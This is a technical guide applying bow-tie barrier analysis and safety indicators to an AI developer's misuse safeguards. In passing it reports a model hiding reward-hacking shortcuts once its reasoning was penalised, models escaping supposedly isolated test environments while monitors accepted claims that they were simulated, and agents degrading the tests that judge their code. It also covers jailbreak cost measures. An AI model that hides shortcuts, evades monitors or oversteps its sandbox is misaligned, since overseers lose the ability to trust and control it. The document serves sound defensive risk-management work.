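A developer that tests every six months therefore has no working classifier about a quarter of the time. Monthly tests would cut the expected number of top events by two thirds without improving the classifier.

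Testing two barriers on the same day creates a dependence between them, because both are most likely to be down just before the next test. If B1 and B2 both had this failure rate and the developer tested them on the same day every six months, they would be down together 7.8 per cent of the time. Testing them alternately, three months apart, would reduce this to 5.3 per cent with the same number of tests.

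A test also has to be able to find the fault. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, split failures into those a test reveals and those it doesn't, and the unrevealed ones accumulate from one test to the next. Suppose a fixed set of harmful requests reveals 80 per cent of the classifier's failures, and the rest occur at a rate of 0.02 a month. After two years, there is a 38 per cent chance that the classifier has a fault this test won't find, however often the developer runs it.

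Lundteigen and Rausand recommend using the average for safety systems that have to respond less than once a year, but a classifier may face an attack every few days. The average still gives the correct expected number of top events if attempts arrive at a steady rate, but the events will cluster in the periods when the barrier is down. Attackers may also tell each other about the gap. If attempts tripled during each outage, testing every six months would lead to about 1.6 top events a year instead of 0.6.

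### A loss-of-control bow-tie with numbers

A bow-tie analysis from June 2026 uses this kind of arithmetic to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It has six threats, including an AI that seeks power and one that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Each threat has a starting probability of 10 to 20 per cent and two or three preventive barriers, most of which have about an even chance of failing. The study multiplies each threat's starting probability by its barriers' chances of failing, then adds the six results.

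Because the inputs are uncertain, the study gives each one a low, a central and a high value. It then runs the calculation 1,000 times, each time picking a random value for every input from its range. The median probability of losing control was 12.8 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results fell between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent.

The study also moved groups of inputs to the ends of their ranges. The starting probabilities of the six threats had the largest effect. The result fell to about 8.2 per cent with all six at their lowest and rose to 17.9 per cent with all at their highest. Changing the inputs for techniques that keep an AI's aims in line with people's moved the result between 11.5 and 14.1 per cent. International governance, shutdown mechanisms and access controls had less effect.

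The interval is narrow mostly because the computer drew each input separately, so a high value for one threat was usually offset by a low value for another. Real errors may not cancel in this way, because experts who underestimate one threat from AI could easily underestimate them all. The study's own results show that moving the six starting probabilities together takes the answer well outside the interval. The answer is about 4 per cent if every threat and preventive barrier is at the optimistic end of its range, and about 30 per cent if every one is at the pessimistic end.

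The assumption of independent barriers has an even larger effect. The central values give about 12 per cent if barriers fail independently, but would give about 38 per cent if the barriers on each line failed together as often as their ratings allow. The study acknowledges that it may underestimate correlated failures. It also uses the same alignment techniques as barriers on three lines but draws their strength separately for each, as if they could be strong on one line and weak on another.

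The failure probabilities also stay fixed until 2070. According to the study, containment becomes less effective as an AI becomes more capable, yet containment has a single range for the whole period, and the diagram has no escalation factors that could change it. Many of the ranges are inferences from sources that give no number.

The calculation is still useful for seeing which inputs most affect the answer, but coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, are better for reporting the risk itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends them wherever historical data are scarce. For the running example, a team might report "between 0.1 and 1 top event a year" and list the assumptions that could move the answer into another band.

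### Barriers that depend on current conditions

A team can also let the failure probabilities change with circumstances. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna et al., 2021) does this for a simulated self-driving car. In its bow-tie, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles, and the top event is the car approaching an obstacle too fast. The preventive barrier is the neural network that drives the car, and the barrier after the top event is automatic emergency braking.

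Each barrier's chance of success depends on what the car's monitors and the weather data show at that moment. The driving network does worse when a camera is blurred or the scene is unlike its training data. The emergency brakes do worse in heavy rain, and they stop working if the radar fails. Hartsell and colleagues estimated these effects by running hundreds of simulated scenes in which only one threat could occur.

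They then compared the changing estimate with a fixed collision rate on 608 simulated outcomes. The changing estimate predicted the collisions better, even though they had calculated the fixed rate from those same collisions. However, the changing estimate predicted too many collisions in the most dangerous scenes.

*ReSonAte* still multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities as if they were independent, but only under a given set of conditions. This assumption is much weaker than full independence because it allows a condition such as heavy rain to weaken several barriers together. Suppose the barriers in the running example have their original failure probabilities in normal periods, but these rise to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.6 in strained periods after a product launch, which make up a tenth of the year.

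| Method | Calculation | Top events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the yearly averages | 100 × 0.14 × 0.07 × 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Calculate each period separately | 90 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.075 | 0.84 |

An estimate based on yearly averages leaves out most of the risk, because the barriers are weak at the same time. Nearly 90 per cent of the expected top events occur in the tenth of the year when the barriers are strained. A developer could estimate the probabilities by running test attacks separately under each condition, for example just after a model upgrade or when the review queue is long.

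For small samples, Hartsell and colleagues add one to the number of failures and two to the number of tests before dividing. If B2 stops all of 40 test attacks after an upgrade, its estimated failure probability is 1 in 42, or 2.4 per cent, rather than zero.

The method has two limits for AI safeguards. The team has to know which conditions matter before it can test them. An attacker might also look for the moment when a safeguard is weakest, whereas rain falls regardless of the condition of the brakes.

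### Weakening without any failed part

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues considered and rejected bow-ties for analysing an AI developer's internal coding agent, which can change the developer's own code. They argue that a bow-tie traces an accident to the failure of individual parts and therefore misses dangers that arise from how working parts interact. It also assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also rejected numerical estimates for loss of control, because there is no agreed way to break it into steps and there are no past catastrophes to count.

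One of the methods they chose instead is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. It describes work as a set of linked activities and asks what happens if several of them are at the edge of their acceptable range together. This produced four patterns:

| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Staff relax several controls for the same reasons, until a problem that one control used to catch passes through all of them |
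| Model swap | A new model arrives overnight, but monitoring is still set up for the old one |
| Codebase saturation | The agent's code fills the tests and documents that reviewers use to judge its later code |
| Anchored review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation first and then checks the code against it |

Correlated drift, in which barriers weaken together, is the most important pattern for a bow-tie. One group sets the permissions, alert thresholds and review rules for all the other activities. Exceptions to the permissions pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review rules stay the same while the codebase grows. Each of these is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and alert fatigue, and they all reduce the safety margin.

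If each barrier on line 1 of the running example becomes 10 per cent more likely to fail every quarter, each will be about twice as likely to fail after two years as at the start. The expected number of top events will have risen from 0.1 to about 1 a year.

A team that compares each quarter only with the one before would probably miss a gradual rise in B1's failure probability. Detecting a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 with reasonable confidence would take about 15,000 test attacks in each quarter. Detecting the full two-year rise, from 0.10 to 0.21, would take only about 160 at the start and 160 at the end. The team should therefore always compare a barrier's condition with the original design, even if last quarter's result is easier to find.

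The model swap is easier to notice, because everyone knows the date of an upgrade. Suppose an upgrade makes all three barriers twice as likely to fail until staff have adjusted them, which takes six weeks. With one upgrade a year, those six weeks carry about as much risk as the other 46. If the developer upgraded every ten weeks instead, it would spend 60 per cent of its time with weakened barriers and expect about 0.5 top events a year. It could avoid most of this added risk by adjusting the barriers before the release.

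Nobody has confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs in a real company. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, which describe how developers intend their controls to work, although the method is meant for observing how people actually work. They used a language model to help suggest patterns, and discarded some that were unrealistic or amounted to ordinary software management. They assumed that the agent is not trying to evade its controls. The patterns are therefore possibilities for a developer to check against its own records.

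### Whether escalation factors answer the objection

For two of the patterns, escalation factors can show how a barrier weakens before it fails. A model swap can be recorded on B2 as "the classifier misses new kinds of attack, because staff have not adjusted it to the upgraded model". Anchored review can be recorded on B3, where reviewers see a risk score before the evidence, which weakens their review.

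The complaint about a missing trigger is also weaker for the running example than for loss of control. An attacker either has or hasn't obtained enough help, even if getting it took months. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on AI risk named after a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes loss of control as a process in which one breach of oversight makes the next easier. A bow-tie with "humans lose control" at its centre has to pick one moment from that process, and the choice may be arbitrary.

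Correlated drift is harder to deal with. A team can write an entry for it on every barrier, but the entries sit on separate lines, and nothing on the diagram shows that the barriers will get worse together. A table with the escalation factors as rows and the barriers as columns can partly fix this by showing which barriers share a factor. Dung and Mai made a similar table of seven training and design techniques for safer AI against seven conditions that might defeat them. In their table, the three cheapest techniques, which all train a model on feedback, share almost all of their weaknesses. They describe the table as exploratory, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

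The version below is for the running example. Each number is how many times more likely the barrier is to fail when the factor is present, and a dash means the factor has no effect. The last column is the sum of both threat lines, which starts at 0.2.

| Escalation factor | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | Top events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' fine-tuning weakens refusals | 5 | – | – | – | 0.6 |
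| Staff approve a new model with the old safeguard tests | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 0.6 |
| The review queue outgrows the staff | – | – | 2 | – | 0.3 |
| Managers cut safety budgets to keep up with a rival | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |

The budget cut raises the risk the most, although it makes no barrier more than twice as likely to fail. Its four entries on the diagram could each look too minor to act on when read separately. The row also shows that all four have the same cause, so one person can be responsible for dealing with it.

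The multipliers are guesses, so a difference between 0.6 and 0.8 means little. With the coarse bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, all four rows would fall in the same band. The team also shouldn't multiply the rows together. The long queue might be a result of the budget cut, so multiplying those two rows could count the same problem twice. Multiplying three of the factors together would also push B1's failure probability above 1.

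Codebase saturation is a loop, so it doesn't fit in the table either. The agent's code weakens the tests, more of its code then passes them, and the barrier and its escalation control decline together. If an AI system helps write the tests or review rules for its own safeguards, the team needs to draw that loop separately and keep some tests that the system cannot change.

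## Choosing indicators of barrier health

A team that gave its classifier (B2) a 5 per cent failure probability in January needs to know whether that figure still holds in June, and it can't wait for an attack to find out. It needs indicators, which are regularly measured figures that change when a barrier gets stronger or weaker. The easiest things to count, such as how many staff have completed a course, often reveal little about whether the barrier works.

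### Leading and lagging indicators

Senior managers are often surprised by what investigators find after a major accident, because they believed the safeguards were working as designed. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), which the British safety regulator wrote with the Chemical Industries Association, is meant to give them earlier warning. It recommends two kinds of indicator for each important safeguard. A leading indicator comes from a routine check that people are doing what the safeguard depends on, such as testing alarms on schedule. A lagging indicator records that the safeguard failed to deliver its intended result, even if nobody was hurt, as when an alarm stays silent during a test.

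HSE's worked example for the alarms at a chemical storage site has one lagging indicator, the number of critical instruments and alarms that fail in use or in a test, and two leading indicators, the percentages of alarm tests and of repairs that staff complete on schedule. At Buncefield, the lagging indicator would have exposed the sticking gauge if supervisors had logged every failure.

Comparing leading and lagging indicators helps to locate a problem. Suppose every reviewer in B3 has completed the yearly training, but the team misses half of the planted test cases. The leading indicator is good and the lagging one is poor, so HSE would conclude that the training doesn't work, and more of it is unlikely to help. If instead the training were overdue but reviewers caught nearly every case, HSE would conclude that the company was measuring something too far removed from what keeps the safeguard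 effective.

That second conclusion is less reliable for an AI developer, because a good result on a lagging indicator may only mean that nobody noticed the failures. HSE advises companies to ask of any outcome, "would you know when this had happened?" Petrol pouring out of a tank is hard to miss, but an attacker who gets help from a model has no reason to report it. The number of known misuse cases could stay at zero while all three barriers on line 1 were failing. Most of a developer's lagging indicators therefore have to come from attacks it stages itself.

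The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, arranges indicators in a four-tier pyramid. Tiers 1 and 2 count escapes of dangerous material, with the more serious ones in tier 1. API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021) describes these two tiers as suitable for national public reporting and the other two as intended for use inside each plant. The previous edition, API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2016), describes tier 3 as challenges to safety systems and tier 4 as operating discipline and management system performance.

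An AI developer could use the same structure. Tier 1 would count model-enabled attacks on essential services, and tier 2 would count attackers who got enough help from the model but did no serious damage. A harmful answer that got past B1 and B2 before a reviewer suspended the account would belong in tier 3, and an overdue test in tier 4. API standardised the definitions for tiers 1 and 2 and lets each company define the rest. AI developers would need shared definitions before anyone could compare their counts of misuse incidents.

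### From a barrier to its indicators

The procedure below adapts HSE's method and adds an expiry date for the data, like the one on B4's evaluation results. The entries are for trained-in refusal (B1), and the thresholds here and in later tables are illustrative.

| Step | Entry for B1 |
|---|---|
| State what the barrier must achieve | The model refuses to help with cyberattacks, even after a customer has fine-tuned it |
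| Find a measure of that result | The share of a set of attack requests that the finished model refuses |
| Add a measure of each important escalation control | The share of fine-tuned models that staff tested before customers could use them |
| Set thresholds | A refusal rate no more than 2 percentage points below the original model's, and 100% of models tested |
| Name an owner | The head of safeguards, who can withhold a model from a customer |
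| Set an expiry date | Three months, or sooner if the model or the known methods of attack change |

The first step prevents the common mistake of choosing a figure because the team already collects it. If the team writes only "the model is safe", almost any figure could seem relevant.

The indicator should measure the result as directly as possible. In its worked example, HSE prefers the share of critical equipment that works properly when inspected to the share of inspections completed on schedule. Staff have to do the inspections anyway to get the first figure. For the same reasons, the refusal rate is a better indicator than a count of completed tests. The team still needs to know the share of models tested, because a high average refusal rate could leave out a model that nobody tested.

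A short list of indicators is better than a complete one. HSE warns that busy managers quickly lose interest in a large set, and in its example each safeguard has one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones. A team can leave a control that rarely changes, such as the wording of the usage policy, off the list and check it in the yearly audit.

HSE wants the management team to set the thresholds, not the person who runs the activity. The head of the review team, for example, has an interest in choosing a threshold that the review team already meets. HSE also accepts that a company may set a threshold wrongly and need to correct it. The management team should record each correction and the reason for it, as it would for a change to the release rule.

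Whether a barrier has a named owner is an easily overlooked indicator of its health. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examined published safety frameworks and related documents and found four control actions, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model, with no named person or team to carry them out. The documents named someone who could expand a model's use, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. The companies may well have owners whom they don't name in public. A developer drawing its own diagram can check in an afternoon whether each barrier has an owner.

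The owner acts on an indicator, but someone else should collect the data. HSE suggests that one person gather all the figures and raise the alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. That person can also withdraw expired results. For hidden faults, the developer can use the test-interval formula to calculate how much protection it loses by testing less often.

### Paired thresholds

How strong a safeguard needs to be depends on what the model can do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) therefore sets thresholds in pairs. A key risk indicator measures the size of a risk source, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must meet the paired threshold. If the developer can't meet the control threshold, it must stop development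 until it can.

Each pair of risk and control thresholds comes from a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Any two of these three values determine the third. In one example from Campos and colleagues, the tolerance is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should ideally set the tolerance, as the American aviation regulator does when it allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They found that no AI developer had explicitly set one.

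#### A pair for the running example

Suppose the developer will accept 0.1 top events a year on threat line 1, where 100 people a year make a serious attempt to get help. If the model is poor at hacking, most of them would not get enough help even with no barriers in the way. The expected number of top events is therefore:

serious attempts × share in which the model's help would be enough × chance that B1, B2 and B3 all fail

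The risk indicator is the share of realistic exploit tasks that the model solves. The table's middle column gives invented expert judgements of what each range of scores would mean for attackers.

| Exploit tasks solved | Attempts in which the model's help would be enough | Highest acceptable chance that all three barriers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 to 50% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
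| Over 50% | Nearly all | 1 in 1,000 |

Under the pair in the bottom row, no more than one serious attempt in 1,000 may get past all three barriers if the model solves more than half of the tasks. If the barriers fail independently, their original ratings just meet this condition, since 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001. But if all of B3's flags come from B2, the joint failure probability is 0.005, and the developer would have to stop.

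Events outside the company can also change the requirement. Campos and colleagues recommend tracking external signs of risk, such as criminals' use of language models. If the number of serious attempts doubled to 200 a year, the acceptable failure probability in the bottom row would halve to 1 in 2,000.

The score depends on how well the testers use the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, improved the instructions and tools it gave one leading model. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A model that solves 45 per cent of the tasks with ordinary tools might therefore belong in the bottom row of the table.

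The weakest part of the method is the middle column. Campos and colleagues suggest using structured expert surveys to work out which test tasks correspond to a real increase in danger, but acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish. If the experts underestimated the model's usefulness to attackers tenfold, the safeguards would have to be ten times stronger than the table specifies. But a developer without paired thresholds makes the same judgement, without stating it, whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough. Writing the pair down lets outsiders see and dispute that judgement.

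Stopping development is also a stricter response than withholding a release. On threat line 1, keeping the model away from customers would remove most of the risk, unless somebody stole the weights. But Campos and colleagues point out that people could lose control of a model during training, and withholding the release would come too late to prevent that.

### Indicators for the four barriers

The table lists at least one indicator for each barrier. Every indicator can look good while its barrier is weak, so the last column gives one way this could happen.

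| Barrier | Measure | Source | Frequency | Threshold | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Refusal rate after fine-tuning | Automated test of the finished model | After every fine-tuning job | At most 2 points below the original model | A secret phrase turns the refusals off |
| B1 and B2 | Expert hours needed to defeat both | Outside testers | Every release, then every three months | At least 40 hours | Somebody publishes a working method after the test |
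| B2 | Monitoring coverage: the share of traffic that the classifier checks | Server logs compared with classifier logs | Daily | 100% | One route into the model is missing from both logs |
| B3 | Planted cases caught | Test accounts in the review queue | Weekly | At least 80% | Reviewers learn what planted cases look like |
| B3 | Delay from flag to decision | Times recorded by the review tool | Daily | No open flag older than 24 hours | Nobody flags the account, so the clock never starts |
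| B4 | Age of the last full evaluation | Evaluation records | Before every release decision | Three months, and the same model version | The evaluation is recent but too easy |
| All four | Number and age of exceptions | Log of changes to safeguards | Monthly | None past its end date | Staff turn an exception into a permanent rule |

#### Expert hours

For B1 and B2, the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of harmful requests, is a more informative indicator than a simple pass or fail. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the time needed varies widely. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and finding one took 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second.

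Safeguards can therefore improve quickly. AISI links the progress to extra layers of protection, including new training methods, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses. These tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than almost any other risk, and AISI found much less progress in other areas. The seven-hour figure is therefore a poor guide for a team working on cyberattacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) is more relevant to that team. It reported in May that AISI's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

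The team should not assume that a more capable model will be harder to attack. AISI found that general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Resistance seems to depend instead on how much effort the developer puts into the model's defences.

The figure can also drop suddenly. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required a new method. If somebody published that method, the next attacker might need only minutes. The result should therefore expire as soon as a working method becomes public, whatever date is on the record.

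Expert hours leave out the work that computers do. In another test described by The Star, AISI's team used a program to send a model thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. Cost in dollars can include both kinds of effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. A team should record such a result as "more than $14,000", because that figure is where the search stopped, not the cost of a successful attack.

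#### Coverage, delays and exceptions

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends several measures of whether safeguards still work in daily use. These measures also suit the running example.

Monitoring coverage matters because a classifier can't block a request that never reaches it. Suppose B2 stops 95 per cent of the harmful requests it checks, but 10 per cent of all harmful requests come through a product that bypasses it. B2 then stops only 85.5 per cent of all harmful requests, so its failure probability is 14.5 per cent instead of 5. A test that sends requests only through the main route would still show 5 per cent. Such gaps do occur. An outside review by METR, published in October 2026, found that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training runs. OpenAI has since corrected this.

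According to the paper, people might shut down a dangerous AI agent too late because the warning reaches them late, or because they get it in time but take too long to decide. B3 can fail in both ways, so the developer should separately record the time from the first harmful request to the flag and the time from the flag to the reviewer's decision. Planted cases make the first measurement possible, because the developer knows exactly when the misuse began.

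An average delay can hide a serious backlog. If reviewers always read the newest flags first, they might close half of each day's flags within an hour and never open the rest. The average delay for closed flags would still be under an hour. The threshold in the table therefore applies to the age of the oldest open flag.

An exception is permission to operate without the usual safeguard. For example, the developer might switch off B2 for a large customer while engineers fix a run of false alarms. A single week-long exception may be reasonable. If 30 exceptions are in force and the oldest is a year old, the barrier on the diagram no longer matches the one in use. HSE's guide has a related indicator, the share of plant changes that managers authorised before staff made them, because late approvals show where people were in a hurry. For an AI developer, a rise in late approvals of safeguard changes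 would be an early sign of competitive pressure.

The paper also proposes comparing the reviewers' workload with their capacity and checking the quality of a sample of their reviews. In B3, a second reviewer could read some of the accounts that the first had cleared. This would find some mistakes that planted cases miss, because the accounts belong to real users.

### What a clean test result can show

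Suppose B2 blocks all 300 attack requests in a test. It would be wrong to record a failure rate of zero. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the test rules out failure rates above about 1 per cent but not lower ones. For other test sizes there is a convenient approximation:

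highest plausible failure rate after n tests with no failures ≈ 3 ÷ n

At a 1 per cent failure rate, 10,000 attempts a month would produce 100 successes. Under the approximation, to support the stricter threshold, a joint failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to stage about 3,000 complete attacks on B1, B2 and B3 without a single success. With 300 such attacks and no successes, it could support only the middle row of the table, which covers models that solve between 20 and 50 per cent of the exploit tasks. If the developer can't run more tests, it should treat the stricter threshold as unmet.

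The 300 requests also have to differ from one another. If they are 30 versions each of ten basic requests, and all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run only ten tests. Even with no failures, a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent would then be plausible.

Requiring a perfect score also means that good classifiers will often fail the test. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half of a 1 per cent limit, would fail on at least one request in 78 per cent of 300-request tests. Staff who see a good barrier fail so often may stop taking the test seriously. A test of 3,000 requests that allows up to 20 failures would pass this classifier about nine times in ten, and would be slightly less likely than the 300-request test to pass a classifier whose true rate is 1 per cent.

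Planted cases have the same limitation. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 in a week, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent, so the team can't be sure that B3 meets its 80 per cent threshold. If they catch 180 of 200 over a month, the range narrows to between 85 and 94 per cent.

#### Attackers do not choose at random

All these calculations treat the test requests as a random sample of what the barrier will face, but an attacker searches for requests that work. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets past B2. A test of 300 random wordings has a 74 per cent chance of missing the weakness. An attacker whose program tries 3,000 wordings has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse it, which brings B2's failure probability for that attacker close to 1.

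Random tests are still a good way to notice that a barrier has changed, for instance because an update disconnected the classifier. They are a poor guide to how long the barrier would withstand a determined attacker, so the table also includes expert hours. A developer with a small budget could automate the random tests and spend its money on the experts.

### Fewer mentions of shortcuts

An indicator can also improve because a person has learned to satisfy it or a model has been trained to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental example at Google. During one training run, the company penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a good score without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

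Shortcuts that the model discussed openly in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A team that counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement, even though its indicator had become much less reliable.

Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Similarly, in the running example, if the developer trained its model to produce fewer answers that B2 flags, the number of flags would fall whether the model gave less harmful help or gave the same help in words that B2 doesn't recognise. Staff could find out which had happened by reading a random sample of the model's answers to known attack requests, or by using a second classifier that was not used in the training.

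The same can happen with staff. If reviewers' bonuses depend on how many planted cases they catch, they may notice that test accounts are always new and have no payment history, and look for those signs instead of misuse. Each barrier therefore needs at least one measure that the developer doesn't use to train a model or reward staff.

### Test environments that were not isolated

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the fault behind the first three incidents was in a third party's environment.

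If Anthropic had kept a bow-tie diagram for these tests, it could have listed "isolated environment" as a passive barrier in good condition. A simple check could test the isolation before each run. A program inside the environment would try to reach an outside address that the developer controls, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. The indicator would be the share of runs that began with this check, and the threshold would be 100 per cent.

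The first count of incidents was also too low. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. It used an AI agent to find the runs in which a model might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Staff came across the missed runs in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other incidents as serious as the four.

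The rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs, about one in 47,000, means very little because most of the environments had no internet connection, so a model in them could not have reached an outside system. A useful rate would count only the runs that had a connection, but nobody could calculate it while the company was mistaken about which runs those were. A developer measuring B2's coverage has the same problem if it gets its list of routes into the model from the team that built B2. Network records would be a better source because they include routes that the team has forgotten.

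Anthropic also checked which of its current safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this.

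A developer can turn this exercise into a regular indicator by testing its current safeguards against its past incidents after every change. There are so few incidents that a percentage would be misleading, so the record should name each incident that a safeguard missed and explain why.

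## Reporting barrier condition and deciding what to do

Test results and logs reduce risk only if someone acts on them, by stopping the operation, repairing a barrier or adding a temporary one. As Johnson and colleagues point out, updating a bow-tie does not reduce the risk. Managers therefore need a record of barrier condition that is simple enough to use in a meeting, and a procedure for deciding how to respond.

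### Five condition states

Johnson and colleagues suggest a colour scheme that a major oil and gas company has used successfully. The last column applies it to the running example.

| State | Colour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Green | In place, available and working as intended | B2 misses 5% of attacks, as designed |
| Partially effective | Yellow | In place and available, but working below its intended level | B3's reviewers read flags three days late |
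| Not effective | Red | Missing or unavailable | An update has disconnected B2 |
| No data | White | Nobody has current information | Staff have not tested B1 on the current model |
| Deactivated | Black | Somebody has turned the barrier off | Staff have switched B2 off for one customer |

Black is an optional subdivision of red for barriers that someone has deactivated. It is worth having because whoever deactivated the barrier can explain that decision and reverse it.

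White covers expired results as well as missing ones. Without it, a team would probably leave the barrier green until somebody proved otherwise.

Some companies mark condition with the symbols +, 0 and − instead. Johnson and colleagues note that people also use these symbols for inherent strength, so a reader could mistake a strong barrier in poor condition for a weak one in good condition.

### Colours or scores

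Other companies have given each barrier a numerical score, and some later stopped. Johnson and colleagues advise against such scores. Somebody has to decide which parts of the barrier to count, how to weight them and how much to deduct when one weakens. This takes a lot of time and invites gaming, and people who see only the total may not know the weights behind it.

An average score can mislead when a barrier needs every step to work. Suppose that in B3 the developer's systems flag 90 per cent of malicious accounts, reviewers read 20 per cent of the flags in time, and every suspension works. B3 then stops only 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 18 per cent of malicious users, although the average of the three steps is 70 per cent. A manager could raise that average to 73 per cent by having the systems flag every malicious account, but B3 would still stop at most 20 per cent of malicious users, and the extra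 flags would lengthen the reviewers' queue.

Colours discard information. A classifier rated yellow might miss 6 per cent of attacks or 40 per cent, so a manager with two yellow barriers and the money to repair one can't tell from the colours which is worse. Nobody can compare a colour with a numerical threshold, either. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that colours also don't show when a barrier is about to turn red.

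Their objections apply mainly to scores that combine unlike things. A measured failure rate is easy to interpret, and somebody else can repeat the test. The team can therefore choose the colour by a written rule and put the measurement next to it, for example "Yellow: missed 12 of 200 attacks on 3 December, current model".

### Dashboards

A dashboard shows the state of every barrier on one screen and updates some of those states automatically. It can prompt repairs and give senior managers and front-line staff the same information. Johnson and colleagues call live dashboards the "holy grail" of the method but also list several faults in them.

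The most serious problem is old data that looks current. The screen shows each barrier's condition as of the last data entry, which may be months or years old. In the running example, B2's entry might come from server logs every minute, while B1's came from a test in the spring. A single "last updated" time at the top of the screen would make both look current. Each entry needs its own test date and model version, and should turn white automatically when the result expires or the model changes.

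Some barriers don't suit live monitoring. For example, a developer can't determine from server logs how many hours an expert would need to defeat B1. A dashboard may also fail to show which weak barrier matters most. In the running example, a yellow B4 is more worrying than a yellow B1 because nothing else protects threat line 2.

Dashboards take a lot of work to build and maintain, and staff may start looking at the status colours instead of examining the barriers. A developer with four barriers could begin with a one-page table that somebody updates by hand before each meeting.

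### One review meeting

Johnson and colleagues propose five questions for regular review meetings. They want people from different disciplines to challenge each barrier, so that the meeting does not simply approve whatever the company is already doing.

Suppose the developer in the running example released a new model ten days ago. Staff last tested B1 on the previous model. B2 is working. The launch attracted more users, so B3 receives 1,300 flags a day but can read only 1,000. The head of safeguards meets the people responsible for evaluations, the classifier, the review team and the product. They record these answers:

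| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Have the threats or the demands on the barriers changed? | Yes. The new model is better at hacking, and traffic is up by 30% |
| 2. What condition are the barriers in? | B1: no data<br>B2: effective, with 5% of attacks missed in a test on the new model<br>B3: partially effective, with 3,000 unread flags and a three-day wait<br>B4: partially effective, because managers released the model without a refusal test |
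| 3. Is it safe to continue, or should the operation stop? | It is not safe to continue unchanged |
| 4. Does continuing require immediate repairs or temporary barriers? | Yes. Restrict new accounts and suspend repeatedly flagged ones |
| 5. In what order should the team restore the barriers? | Refusal test, then the review backlog, then the release procedure |

The third answer depends on what the missing test result might be. The developer's design allows for 0.1 top events a year on threat line 1. The team judges that the three-day wait raises B3's failure probability from 0.2 to 0.5. If the new model refuses as well as the old one, the expected number of top events rises to 0.25 a year. If it hardly refuses, the expected number rises to 100 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 a year. Even the lower figure is above the design level, so the backlog needs attention whatever the test result.

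The team then compares four options.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a feature: turn off long unattended sessions | Removes the setting in which the model can help an attacker most | Many honest customers need it, and short sessions could still help an attacker |
| Restrict access: give new accounts the old model | The last test of B1 still applies to the old model | Some attackers already have accounts |
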